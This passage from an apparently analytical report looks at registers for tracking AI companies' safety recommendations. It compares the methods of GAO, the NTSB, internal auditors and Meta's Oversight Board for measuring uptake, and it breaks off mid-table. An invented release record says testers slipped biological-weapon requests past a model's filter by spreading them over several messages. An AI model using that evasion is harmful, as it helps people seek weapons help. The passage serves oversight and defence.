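- **Closing evidence:** what someone would need to see before marking the work as done. Both sides should agree on this at the start, when neither knows how the work will turn out.
- **Response and reasons:** accept, accept in part or reject, with an explanation.
- **Remaining risk:** the name of the person who accepts whatever danger is left.

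The record should also include whether management had already planned to take the action, because otherwise nobody could later distinguish advice that changed a plan from advice that agreed with it.

The record below is invented, including the company's staff, the model and the test results.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Number and kind | 41, release recommendation |
| Issued | Tuesday 3 March 2026 |
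| Issuer | Helen Marsh, biological risk testing team |
| Addressee | Tomas Berg, chief product officer, who can move the launch |
| Action asked for | Do not release the Heron 2 model in the chat app or to outside developers until the safety filter reads whole conversations instead of single messages |
| Risk addressed | Help with making a biological weapon. When testers spread dangerous requests over several messages, the filter missed 14 out of 200 |
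| Severity | High, the second of four levels |
| Deadline | Answer by Thursday 5 March; action before the launch, which the company plans for Tuesday 10 March |
| Closing evidence | A tester from outside the filter team tries 200 new requests, and the filter misses no more than two |
| Already planned? | Partly. The product team intended to make the change in April |
| Response | 5 March: accept in part. Developers must wait until the filter passes the test. The chat app launches on 10 March with the old filter |
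| Reasons | The app limits each user to 40 messages a day, and the company has promised customers the launch date |
| Issuer's reply | The daily limit gives little protection, because the successful attempts took between four and nine messages |
| Remaining risk accepted by | Joan Pryor, chief executive, 5 March |
| Earlier versions | Marsh's draft of 2 March rated the risk as critical. She lowered the rating after a colleague repeated the tests |

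If the company had recorded only "accepted in part", its board would not know that it had released the chat app with a fault the testers had already exploited. The full entry also lets directors ask Pryor why she thought a limit of 40 messages would stop an attack that needed nine. The field for the remaining risk should always contain a person's name. If it contained "the leadership team", each member could later say that someone else had made the decision.

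Marsh's reply has a precedent in the auditors' standards. The 2017 version gave no explicit guidance on disagreements between auditors and managers. The 2024 standards require auditors to follow an established method for both sides to state their positions and reasons and reach a resolution. The Institute of Internal Auditors suggests that the head of audit work with senior management to resolve the dispute, and says the final report may include a formal statement from each side.

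An AI company would have to do this in hours if a launch were close. It would also need someone outside senior management to settle a dispute with the chief executive. In the invented case, Marsh's objection should reach the board's safety committee on 5 March, while the directors still have five days to intervene.

### Advice that someone softens or drops

An accurate register can still mislead the board if someone weakened the advice before it was entered. In *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (2015), Larry Rittenberg and Patricia Miller examined how often this happens to chief audit executives, who lead internal audit teams. Miller describes the research as 23 interviews at large companies, global organisations and government bodies, plus a focus group and a short survey of chief audit executives in North America. The survey had 494 respondents, according to FM Magazine's *“Pervasive”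 pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015).

Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors* reports that 54.7% of the internal auditors it covers had been directed at least once to omit or modify an important finding, and 49.0% had been directed not to audit a high-risk area. It also reports that 31.5% had been ordered to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

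These numbers show how many auditors had ever experienced such pressure, not how many findings it affected. Auditors who had experienced it may also have been more likely to answer. A much larger survey from the same year produced lower figures. Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* reports that 23% of about 10,000 internal auditors around the world had been ordered to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Among chief audit executives, 29% reported such pressure.

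Rittenberg thinks the second survey corroborates the first, but 29% is far below 54.7%. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the worldwide survey asked only about suppression or significant changes. Some of the pressure was legitimate disagreement about the facts. Even at the lower figure, a company should not assume its register contains everything its safety staff wanted to say.

The source of the pressure differed by rank. Of the chief audit executives who had experienced it, 38% named the chief executive as a source. Junior staff most often named their own audit department (44%). The survey did not establish why, but Rittenberg suggests that inexperienced auditors may raise trivial issues or explain them badly. In that case, a supervisor who changes the report is doing their job properly. But a supervisor who wants to avoid trouble with an executive would make the same kind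 of edit.

Miller's interviewees described subtler methods. One executive gave the chief executive and the board a personal version of events before the head of audit could present the results. Another chief executive, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the head of audit to avoid direct knowledge of the problem.

In a similar case at Instagram, which Meta owns, in-house counsel removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before Instagram's chief executive saw it, to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". State lawyers revealed this at a federal trial in California in August 2026. "This is all news to me," he told the court, according to Law360's *'News To Me'*. A register that began with the final presentation would have omitted the removed data and shown that he responded to everything he received.

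One remedy is to save drafts automatically, with the time and the name of whoever made each change. Anyone reviewing the entry could then see that "do not launch" had become "consider additional monitoring" and ask why. The drafts would also protect a supervisor who had good reasons for a change, as in the invented record, where a second round of tests justified a lower rating.

Staff should also be able to make entries without a manager's approval. Each entry would go to the addressee, the register's keeper and the head of the team at the same time. The head of the team could add an objection but not delete the entry. This would produce more weak recommendations, so the company could mark the entries that the head of the team supports and report those separately. The keeper should not work for any of the executives who receive the advice, which is another reason to give the job to an internal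 audit team.

Neither remedy helps if a manager prevents the work that would have led to the advice. Under the Yellow Book, auditors should report any significant limits on their access to information, including refusals and excessive delays. The register could similarly include tests a manager cancelled and data a team requested but did not receive.

Some people will still censor themselves before writing anything. The company could use an anonymous annual survey to ask safety staff whether they had dropped or softened any advice, and whether someone had told them to. The answers would be imprecise, but they would give the board some idea of how much the register misses. If many people preferred not to answer, that alone would be a reason to investigate.

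### Legal exposure and candour

The most serious objection to a register is that it would give a future opponent in court a dated list of the dangers a company knew about and chose to accept. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other (discovery). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) points out that lawyers therefore routinely warn employees to be careful about what they write. An employee's speculation can look like the company's conclusion, and a casual remark such as "this is negligence" can be used as evidence against the company. If staff expect their words to appear in court, they may stop giving frank advice, or the company may stop asking for it.

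Meta provides some evidence for this concern. In 2021, after the Wall Street Journal reported on the company's internal research into Instagram's effects on teenage girls, Mark Zuckerberg suggested in an email that Meta should do less research of this kind. He noted that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this" (9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research*). In August 2026, a senior Meta data analyst made the milder argument to a Tennessee jury that the company should keep its user research private because outsiders would misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). The email shows a chief executive considering whether it would be safer to know less, but Zuckerberg was reacting to a press report, so it does not show that discovery alone would discourage research.

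Meta's court cases also show how hard it is to keep such material confidential. In October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge examined four documents in which Meta researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. According to the court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers had told researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work on harm to teenagers. One document concerned a presentation the researchers had planned to give Meta's executives.

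Conversations between a company and its lawyers are normally privileged, so the other side cannot see them. The judge ordered Meta to hand over the documents under an exception for advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause that this had happened and did not decide whether it had. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*).

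Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the crime-fraud exception. The federal court found no irreversible change to the evidence because the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice both still existed. Field (2026) also reported the federal decision in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. The state court held that legal advice about the direction of research, or about whether to publish it, stays privileged as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. But the other side can still comment on the research itself.

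In July, the highest court in Washington, D.C., left the original order in place because Meta had not shown a "clear and indisputable" right to have it withdrawn (Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*). That standard is demanding, so the ruling does not mean that the court agreed with the judge's reasoning. The courts therefore still disagree about when a company loses its privilege.

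In May 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California ruled that messages from in-house lawyers urging changes to a slide deck were privileged, but ordered Meta to produce the original deck (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026)). The Daily Journal also reported that in August the trial judge in the same litigation said a lawyer's business advice is not necessarily protected. A company therefore cannot count on keeping its safety register out of court by copying a lawyer on every entry. It should assume that a judge may order it to produce the register, including any drafts.

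Keeping the drafts still has a legal advantage, because the surviving versions helped Meta in the federal case. A company without a register would still have incriminating documents, like the four in Washington, which were informal exchanges among researchers. If it relies on chat messages, it may have plenty of evidence that someone raised an alarm but no record of why an executive thought the risk was acceptable. A register would at least include the executive's reasons, although bad reasons would make the company's position worse.

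Careful writing can reduce legal risk without weakening the advice. Staff should describe what they tested, what happened and what they want done, and leave conclusions about negligence to lawyers. The Yellow Book similarly advises auditors to avoid adjectives that imply criticism the evidence doesn't support. Lawyers can comment in a separate document, but they should not be able to edit an entry or stop it from reaching the decision-maker.

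Restricting access would help prevent leaks like those that prompted Zuckerberg's email. Most employees do not need to read the full register, and very few should be able to see entries about weapons or security flaws. But a court could still order the company to hand over the register. Publishing only totals would keep the text of the entries private, though a striking total could lead a plaintiff to ask for the entries behind it.

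Staff who fear retaliation need a different kind of protection. Miller reports that auditors have been dismissed, excluded from information and refused extra resources. A protected channel would let an employee send an entry straight to the board's safety committee, which could withhold the employee's name from the executives concerned. In a small team, those executives may be able to identify the author from the subject alone, so the company would also need a rule against retaliation and someone outside management to enforce it.

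These measures would not remove the legal risk, and some executives would probably still prefer no register. But legal risk is a poor reason to go without one for models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Without a register, the company would still face the danger itself, and its directors would be less likely to hear about it before launch.

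## Deciding when a recommendation has been carried out

Each entry in the register lists the evidence that would show the company had done the work, but someone still has to examine that evidence and close the entry. That person has a lot of control over the uptake rate. In the invented Heron 2 case, the product chief, Tomas Berg, might close the entry as soon as his engineers had installed the new filter. Helen Marsh, who made the recommendation, would wait until a tester had tried 200 requests.

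### Who may close a recommendation

Letting managers close the recommendations they receive takes the least effort. They know the work well, but they are judging themselves, and they may compare the result with what they agreed to do instead of what the adviser asked for. This is how federal managers reach "final action" on an inspector general's recommendation.

GAO decides when to close its own recommendations, as do two US accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB). At the CSB, staff evaluate each response and the board members vote on its status. A recommendation stays open until the recipient has provided evidence of appropriate action. Because an issuer knows what its recommendation was meant to achieve, it is less likely to accept a token response.

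But issuers also benefit from a high uptake rate, because it makes their advice look useful. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*, which supports its budget request, GAO tells Congress that agencies and Congress typically implement more than 70% of its recommendations. This isn't evidence that GAO closes recommendations too easily, but an AI safety team that has to defend its staff numbers every year would feel the same temptation to do so. Its members also have to get on with the executives whose work they judge.

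A third party can check both sides by repeating the tests on a sample of closed entries. This takes less work than checking every entry, but if an auditor picks 30 at random from a long list and finds nothing wrong, about one in ten of all the closures could still be unsound. A random sample helps estimate how far to trust the register, but it can easily miss the most important false closure.

An AI company could combine the last two arrangements. The issuer would close each entry, and an internal audit team would re-check every closure in the top two severity levels and a random sample of the rest. Managers could submit evidence and appeal a refusal, but they could not close entries themselves. If the company dissolved the issuer's team, the auditors would take over its entries. The check on a release recommendation has to happen before the launch, so the company would need to reserve a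 tester's time in advance.

### The NTSB's status codes

The NTSB has issued more than 13,000 recommendations since 1967, to companies as well as public bodies. Its *Status Explanation* defines codes that distinguish a recipient's reply from completed work. The table applies these codes to Marsh's recommendation that the company hold back Heron 2 until its safety filter reads whole conversations. Each example shows a different way the invented case could have gone.

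| NTSB status | Meaning | Heron 2 example |
|---|---|---|
| Open – Await Response | The NTSB has just issued the recommendation | Marsh makes the entry on 3 March |
| Open – Response Received | The board has not yet approved its staff's evaluation of the answer | Berg replies, and Marsh has not yet assessed his reply |
| Open – Acceptable Response | The planned action would comply once complete | Berg agrees to delay the launch until the filter passes |
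| Open – Acceptable Alternate Response | A different plan would meet the same objective | Berg offers to block all biology questions at launch |
| Open – Unacceptable Response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB wants it to reconsider | Berg insists on launching the chat app with the old filter |
| Closed – Acceptable Action | The finished action complies | The new filter passes its test before the launch |
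| Closed – Acceptable Alternate Action | A different finished action meets the objective | Testers cannot get past the block on biology questions |
| Closed – Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the NTSB envisioned | The company also puts the new filter on its older models |
| Closed – Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and further discussion would be pointless, or it missed the time limit | The chat app launches with the old filter |
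| Closed – Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never answered | The app launches and Berg has not replied |
| Closed – Reconsidered | The NTSB accepts the reasons for rejecting the advice, or the recipient already complied or was the wrong one | Marsh finds that her team tested an outdated filter |
| Closed – No Longer Applicable | Events have removed the reason for the recommendation | The company cancels Heron 2 |
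| Closed – Superseded | A newer recommendation includes the necessary parts of this one | Marsh issues a wider one that also covers images |

The most useful distinction for an AI company is between an acceptable response and an acceptable action. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security agreed to update its guidance on AI risks. The NTSB would have rated that agreement only "Open – Acceptable Response", and could have downgraded it to "unacceptable" once the delay became too long, even though the department never changed its answer.

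The codes for alternatives let an executive use a cheaper solution if the issuer agrees that it works. Berg's daily message limit would fail because the attacks needed so few messages.

Separate closing codes also prevent a refusal from looking like a success, as it would in a report that gave only the total number of closed recommendations. In July 2019 the NTSB (2019) announced that it had closed eight recommendations linked to its list of most wanted safety improvements. Recipients had taken acceptable action on four, taken an acceptable alternative on one and exceeded the recommendation on another. The NTSB closed the seventh because the action was unacceptable, and replaced the eighth with a newer recommendation that was still open.

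An AI company should change three things before copying the NTSB's system. The NTSB defines acceptable action by what the recipient's response "indicates", but a company should require evidence that the action was completed. The "reconsidered" status covers both bad advice and advice the recipient was already following, and a company needs to separate these to know whether its safety team has any influence. Finally, if the company launches against a recommendation, it should close the entry as unacceptable, not as "no longer applicable".

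### How Meta and its Oversight Board count the same advice

The closest precedent in the technology industry is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it can decline the Board's wider recommendations as long as it responds to them publicly within 60 days. The Board is an outside body with its own leadership, and Meta pays for it through a trust and cannot take back money already committed. This makes the Board more independent than a safety team on Meta's payroll would be.

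For each recommendation, the Board assesses what Meta has done and asks for proof. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives these totals for 18 August 2025:

| Oversight Board's assessment | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
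| Meta says it has done the work or already does it, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after studying feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The rows add up to 315, two fewer than the 317 recommendations the Board had issued, and the shares here are out of 315.

Meta gives each recommendation two labels, one for its commitment, such as "Implementing in Part" or "Assessing Feasibility", and one for the current status. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had committed to implementing, or exploring whether it could implement, 81% of 309 recommendations. The latest figure, from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), is 80% of 326 at the end of 2025.

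In mid-2025 Meta could cite 81%, while the Board could show full implementation of 19%. Both figures can be right, because Meta included recommendations it had only agreed to consider, while the Board required published proof. The first four rows of the Board's table add up to 77%, which is close to Meta's figure, although the categories don't match exactly. Meta and the Board therefore seem to disagree more about which recommendations Meta has finished carrying out than about which it has refused.

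Meta's status labels make it harder to tell whether a recommendation has been carried out. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, updated on 7 August 2026, defines "Complete" as having finished full or partial implementation "in line with our response". Meta therefore measures its work against its own response to a recommendation, as federal managers do. The label "No Further Updates" covers both advice that Meta has rejected and advice that it says it already follows. Two recommendations that Meta answered in May 2026 have this label. Meta refused one, which called for a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. In reply to the other, it said it already had a way to detect dangerous misinformation in a crisis without relying on outside partners.

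The Oversight Board now often states in advance what would count as implementing a recommendation, so an outsider can compare that test with Meta's explanation. In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta gave updates on 89 recommendations and marked 21 complete, eight of which concerned transparency. For at least four of those eight, Meta's evidence did not meet the Board's test.

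Two of the four concerned the Meta Content Library, which replaced CrowdTangle, an older tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts. The Board wanted a survey in which at least 75% of a representative sample of users said they could reasonably carry on their research with the new library. Meta described improvements it had made after hearing from users, but reported no survey. The Board also wanted a list of everyone who had used CrowdTangle and how long each had waited for access to the library, with at least 75% waiting no more than three weeks. Meta refused to share the list for privacy reasons. Privacy may be a fair reason to withhold the list, but not the waiting times, which Meta could have published without names.

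The other two came from the Board's advice on COVID-19 misinformation. The Board asked for a published summary of research into whether Meta's penalties worked, and for a separate section in a regular report on governments' requests to remove health misinformation. Meta pointed to existing pages and reports. It had labelled all four commitments "Implementing in Part", so it was not claiming to have done everything, but a reader who saw only the word "Complete" would not know that.

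Meta's list of Oversight Board recommendations is sometimes hard to match with the Board's own. After Facebook suspended Donald Trump, the Board asked for figures on restricted accounts by region and country. Meta calls this recommendation 18 and considers it complete because it publishes such data for EU member states. The Board numbers it 17 in an older tracking document and records only progress, though it may have changed its assessment since then. An AI company can avoid part of this confusion by giving each recommendation one permanent number.

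The same document rates Meta's answers separately from its actions. Meta gave a "comprehensive" response to a request for a public list of the organisations it considers dangerous, but then declined to publish one. It gave a poor response to a request that it always tell users which rule they had broken, but partly carried it out. Meta's answers, like the Justice Department's first replies to GAO about face recognition, did not reliably predict what it would do.

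### Re-checking work that managers call finished

In a follow-up audit, an auditor tests whether actions that management has declared complete really are. The Board's tracking is a limited version of this. In August 2025, it listed 154 recommendations that Meta had either shown it had at least partly implemented or said it had completed or already followed. Published information proved that Meta had fully implemented 60 (39%) and partly implemented 47 (31%). For the other 47, the only evidence was Meta's own statement.

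An unproven claim may still be true. Meta may have changed an internal system that it has good reasons not to describe in public, and the Board admits it never gets as much access as it would like. An auditor inside an AI company could settle many such cases by looking at the system, as inspectors general can at federal agencies.

A follow-up audit at an AI company should start from the recommendation's original wording, because a manager's summary may have narrowed the request. The auditor would then repeat the closing test on the product that customers use. For Heron 2, that means sending 200 new requests through the chat app, since a filter that works on a test server may not be running in the app. The auditor should record the result as done, partly done, not done or impossible to tell. Results that are impossible to tell should be counted separately, or managers could improve their results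 by keeping poor records.

Headline figures from the body that issued the recommendations also need checking. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, reports that Meta "implemented 75%" of the Board's more than 300 recommendations. The annual report had used a similar figure, 74%, for recommendations that were implemented, in progress or, according to Meta, already its practice. The review used one word for most of the Board's carefully defined categories, which made both Meta and the Board look more successful.

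### Partial implementation

Since 2011, GAO has made 2,148 recommendations to agencies and Congress on reducing duplication and saving money. It reports that by March 2026 they had fully addressed 1,538 and partially addressed another 124. The uptake rate is 72% if only full implementation counts, 77% if partial implementation also counts, and about 74% if each partial case counts as half.

Counting partial cases makes far more difference in the Oversight Board's figures, where it raises the implementation rate from 19% to 34%. Between the Board's 2023 and 2024 annual reports, proven partial implementations also increased slightly more than proven full ones, by 17 compared with 15.

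Half points are a bad idea for safety advice, because half the work may remove much less than half the risk. In the Heron 2 case, someone who wanted help with a biological weapon could use the chat app, which still had the old filter. In other cases the first step removes most of the risk, so half a point gives the company too little credit.

A company should publish separate figures for fully and partly implemented recommendations. It should keep each partly implemented recommendation open, as GAO does with its status "open – partially addressed", and describe what remains to be done. If the company decides to do no more, it should close the recommendation as partly implemented and never count it as fully implemented.

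A recommendation can be closed without being carried out. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2025) reports that GAO had closed 96 of 114 recommendations, or 84%, about how the government sets and reports its goals. Two of the 96 were closed without being implemented because time or circumstances had made the advice invalid. Even so, one of GAO's headings reads "Agencies Have Addressed All Recommendations". Treating closed recommendations as implemented causes only a tiny error here, but the error could be much larger at an AI company that closed release recommendations after each launch.

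### Closed recommendations that come undone

AI companies change their products constantly, so a closure can be correct in March and wrong by June.

A company may add a safeguard and later remove it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop proactively scanning its platforms for "less severe policy violations". Mark Zuckerberg said the earlier efforts had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship, but the company gave no examples or error rates, according to The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). Meta's Oversight Board responded to the wider overhaul with 17 recommendations. The Board has had trouble keeping track of measures it had already obtained. In a recommendation that Meta answered in February 2026, it asked for something comparable to an earlier feature that let users correct a post before publishing it, if that feature was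 "no longer in effect".

To prevent this, engineers should attach the register number to the safeguard's code or settings. Anyone who tries to switch it off would then see why it exists, and switching it off would automatically reopen the register entry. The company could still remove a safeguard that did more harm than good, but a named person would have to give the reasons and evidence, and the issuer could object. An auditor should also check that the safeguard is running three months after closure and every six months after that.

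Some recommendations ask only for a test, which a company can run and then ignore. If Marsh had asked for a biology test and Heron 2 had failed it, Berg could truthfully report that he had followed her advice even if he ignored the result. The entry should state beforehand what the company will do in response to each result, such as delay if the filter misses more than two requests out of 200. It should stay open until the decision-maker has seen the result and recorded a decision. A failed test should also lead to a new recommendation to fix the fault.

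An organization can adopt a written policy that nobody follows. In April 2023, GAO recommended that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publish regular progress reports on goals shared by several agencies, and a further report at the end of each four-year period. GAO closed the first recommendation after OMB had published quarterly updates for a year. It closed the second in April 2025 on weaker evidence, because a new law required the final report. OMB had already set goals in only three of the five management areas that an earlier law required, so the new law did not guarantee that OMB would publish the report.

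An AI company should close a recommendation for a new policy only after staff have used the policy in real cases. For a rule about reporting incidents, an auditor could read the first 20 reports and look for incidents that staff should have reported but did not. For a rule about launches, the auditor could check whether the next two launches followed it. This would keep some recommendations open for most of a year, which seems reasonable for a standing recommendation. In the meantime, the company can record in its register that the policy exists but nobody has yet verified its use.

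Successor models create the problem that government auditors are least likely to recognise. A company may fix Heron 2 properly and then train Heron 3 from an earlier version, or build it with a different filter. The recommendation named Heron 2, so its entry would still be correctly marked closed, even if Heron 3 had the same flaw. Each entry should specify whether it applies to one model, a family of models or every model the company releases. Before launching a successor, the company should list the closed entries that apply to it and repeat their closing tests. Major models come out every few months, so repeating the tests would be expensive unless the company automated the routine ones and kept its human testers for the most severe risks.

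After a serious AI incident, the safety team should review every earlier recommendation on the same subject, including those it closed long ago. In its report on the 2009 crash of a Colgan Air flight near Buffalo, New York, the NTSB reassessed recommendations it had issued years earlier. It rated the responses to at least two open ones as unacceptable, and closed at least four others as unacceptable, replacing them with new recommendations.

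The NTSB has no status for reopening a recommendation, so a company would have to add one. The issuer, the auditor and the register's keeper should each be able to reopen an entry, and the manager responsible should have no veto. A reopened entry should keep its original number and date, because a new date would make a two-year-old fault look newly discovered. The company should also correct any uptake rate it has already reported to the board, and say whether the work was completed and later undone or was never finished.

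## Calculating the uptake rate

Once a company has checked which recommendations in its register it actually carried out, it can calculate the uptake rate as a percentage. It must choose which recommendations to include and how long to wait for them to be carried out. Those choices can change the result by more than 20 percentage points.

The calculation starts with a cohort, which is all the recommendations issued in the same period and followed for the same length of time. The uptake rate is:

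**recommendations fully implemented within the window ÷ all recommendations issued in the cohort**

The window is a fixed period, such as 12 months, that starts on the day the adviser issues each recommendation. Rejected and unanswered recommendations stay in the denominator. With a 12-month window, a recommendation that the company finishes implementing in month 13 counts as a miss, although the company can report the late work separately. A partially implemented recommendation also counts as a miss.

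GAO measures by fiscal year instead. Its rate for 2025 is the share of recommendations made in fiscal year 2020 that agencies had implemented by the end of fiscal year 2025. Agencies had almost six years to implement a recommendation from October 2019 and five years for one from September 2020. The difference hardly matters over such a long period, but with a one-year window, the same method would allow almost twice as long for a recommendation made in January as for one made in December.

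### Why the number of open recommendations misleads

The number of open recommendations is easier to obtain because it doesn't require waiting for a window to end. But it rises whenever auditors issue recommendations faster than agencies close them. GAO (2024) counted 5,480 open recommendations in March 2024, up from 5,226 in its previous year's report, and explained that it had made more new recommendations than it had closed. By October 2025 the number was over 5,700, according to GAO.

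The number of open recommendations also falls when auditors issue fewer new ones, as inspectors general have done while their offices shrank. GAO made 1,173 new recommendations in fiscal year 2026, down from 1,833 the year before. If agencies closed the same number in both years, the list would be 660 shorter than if GAO had made 1,833 again. At an AI company, the number might rise just when the safety team is most useful, because the team has doubled its testing before a launch and found twice as many faults.

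Sorting the list by age makes it more informative. Of the 5,480 recommendations open in March 2024, GAO had made 4,169 within the previous four years, so many of them may have just needed more time. A board would learn more from a list of the 1,311 older ones.

A percentage can also mislead if it combines recommendations of different ages. GAO (2008) reported that the Department of Defense had implemented 62% of the recommendations it had received since fiscal year 2001. A year later, GAO (2009) put the figure at 61%. The overall rate barely changed, but GAO also published the results by year of issue, so readers can compare recommendations of the same age.

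| Years since the fiscal year of issue | Implemented by October 2008 | Implemented by September 2009 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One | 12% | 5% |
| Two | 30% | 25% |
| Three | 47% | 43% |
| Four | 82% | 71% |
| All recommendations since 2001 | 62% | 61% |

At every age, the newer cohort was between 4 and 11 points behind the one before it. The combined rate barely moved because more than half of the recommendations came from 2001 to 2004, and the department had dealt with nearly all of those. The table does not show why the slowdown happened. The department may have become less responsive, or GAO may have started asking for harder things.

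The two reports also give different sizes for the fiscal year 2003 cohort, with 508 recommendations in the earlier report and 500 in the later one. A difference of eight has little effect on GAO's rate, but it could change a small company's rate considerably. A company should finalize the list of recommendations in each cohort when the period ends and explain any later correction.

### How GAO's rate depends on its window

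GAO followed each year's recommendations for four years until 2024, when it switched to five. The table combines figures from GAO and GAO's *Performance*, a web page that includes the results for 2026.

| Fiscal year of the result | Recommendations made in | Window | Implemented |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 2020 | 2016 | Four years | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | Four years | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | Four years | 77% |
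| 2023 | 2019 | Four years | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | Four years | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | Five years | 77% |
| 2026 | 2021 | Five years | 78% |

The increase from 70% to 77% in 2025 comes entirely from counting the same recommendations, those made in fiscal year 2020, a year later. It doesn't show whether agencies had become more responsive to newer advice.

GAO gave a reasonable explanation for the change. The problems it examines have become more complex and often involve several agencies, so solving them takes longer. Its historical data showed that agencies kept working on recommendations in the fifth year, which raised the rate by an average of four percentage points. From those data it projected 70% after four years and 74% after five. The 70% looks low beside the other four-year results in the table, so it may reflect recent recommendations more than the long-term average.

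GAO disclosed the new window in a note to its results, but publishing both rates for a few years would have been better. The four-year rate for recommendations made in 2021 would have helped show whether the drop to 70% was a single bad year or the start of a decline.

Even with the extra year, GAO missed its 80% target in 2025 and 2026, and it has kept that target for 2027. According to GAO's *Getting Closure on Our Recommendations* (2016), the rate averaged 80% between fiscal years 2010 and 2015, so agencies seem to act on GAO's advice somewhat more slowly than they did a decade ago.

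An AI company should choose its window before it knows the results. If it later has a good reason to change the window, it should report the old and new rates side by side for at least two years.

### One set of recommendations, several rates

Suppose the safety staff of an AI company issue 40 recommendations in a year. Executives accept 34 and reject six. Within 12 months of issue, the company has implemented 26 of the accepted recommendations and closed four of the rejected ones as not implemented. Ten are still open, including two rejected ones that the safety staff continue to press.

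The company could then report any of three rates:

- **87% of closed recommendations** (26 of 30)
- **76% of accepted recommendations** (26 of 34)
- **65% of all recommendations** (26 of 40)

All three figures are arithmetically correct, but only the 65% measures how often the company follows its safety staff's advice. The 76% is useful for measuring whether executives keep their promises, although an executive can raise it by rejecting anything difficult. The 87% is the least useful because it leaves out every recommendation that the company has neither finished nor formally abandoned.

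The gap can be much wider in practice. GAO's *Director of National Intelligence*, published in September 2026, covers 139 recommendations made since 2011 to the office that coordinates the US intelligence agencies. The office had implemented 76, and GAO had closed another six for other reasons, such as the end of a programme. GAO divided by all 139 and reported a rate of 55%. Dividing by only the 82 closed recommendations would have given 93%. The 55% rate also has no fixed window, so it includes recent recommendations that the office has had little time to implement.

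The company's 65% rate also weights every recommendation equally. Suppose ten of the 40 were severe and the company implemented three of them (30%). It must then have implemented 23 of the 30 less serious ones (77%), and the overall rate looks respectable mainly because of those.

One way to take this into account is to give severe recommendations more weight:

**weighted rate = total weight of implemented recommendations ÷ total weight of all recommendations**

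If a severe recommendation counts five times as much as any other, the company's weighted uptake rate is (3 × 5 + 23) ÷ (10 × 5 + 30), or 38 out of 80, which is 47.5%. Nobody can show that five is the right weight, and the rate would be 58% with a weight of two or 41% with a weight of ten. Someone who could choose the weight after seeing the results could choose the headline rate. The separate rate for severe recommendations, 3 out of 10, is easier to understand and harder to adjust, so a company should publish that first and treat any weighted rate as an extra.

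Recommendations tied to a release also need their own rate, which counts only those carried out before the launch. Suppose 12 of the 40 were of this kind. The company carried out five before the launch (42%) and three after it, and closed the other four as not implemented. The 65% includes the three late ones. A stricter count would exclude them, leaving 23 out of 40, or 58%.

### How much small numbers can show

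GAO makes well over a thousand recommendations in a typical year, so a few unusual cases hardly affect its uptake rate. But an AI company may issue only ten severe recommendations in a year, so a single decision would change its rate by ten percentage points.

If a board only wants to know what the company did last year, 3 out of 10 is exact. Uncertainty arises when directors treat the figure as a sign of how the company generally responds to severe warnings. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate that uncertainty. For a rate *p* based on *n* recommendations, the 95% interval is:

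**[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96**

For 3 out of 10, the Wilson interval is about 11% to 60%. The company might usually ignore severe warnings, or it might usually follow more than half of them and have followed unusually few that year. For 26 out of 40, the interval is about 50% to 78%. The simpler formula in introductory textbooks works badly for small groups. If a company implemented none of ten recommendations, that formula would give a range of 0% to 0%, whereas the Wilson interval would be 0% to 28%.

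Even the Wilson interval is probably too narrow, because it assumes that decisions are independent. An executive who receives four recommendations from the same test report may accept or reject them together, which is closer to making one decision than four.

If the company implemented five of ten severe recommendations the following year, the new range would be about 24% to 76%, which overlaps heavily with the old one, so directors could not yet conclude that uptake had improved. They could combine several years to get a steadier rate, but with only ten severe recommendations, reading all ten entries would be more useful.

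### Estimating the rate before the window ends

With a 12-month window, a company cannot calculate the final rate for its 2026 cohort until the end of 2027. A survival curve gives an earlier estimate. Medical researchers use these curves when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Here, the curve shows the share of recommendations still open over time.

The method uses older recommendations to estimate what will happen to newer ones. For recommendations of each age, the analyst calculates what share of those open at the start of a year the organisation implemented during that year. Multiplying the shares not implemented at each successive age gives an estimate of how much of a new cohort will remain unimplemented. The two GAO reports on the Department of Defense contain enough information to calculate the yearly shares for the year between them.

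| Year since issue | Open at the start | Implemented during the year | Closed without implementation | Estimated total implemented by a new cohort |
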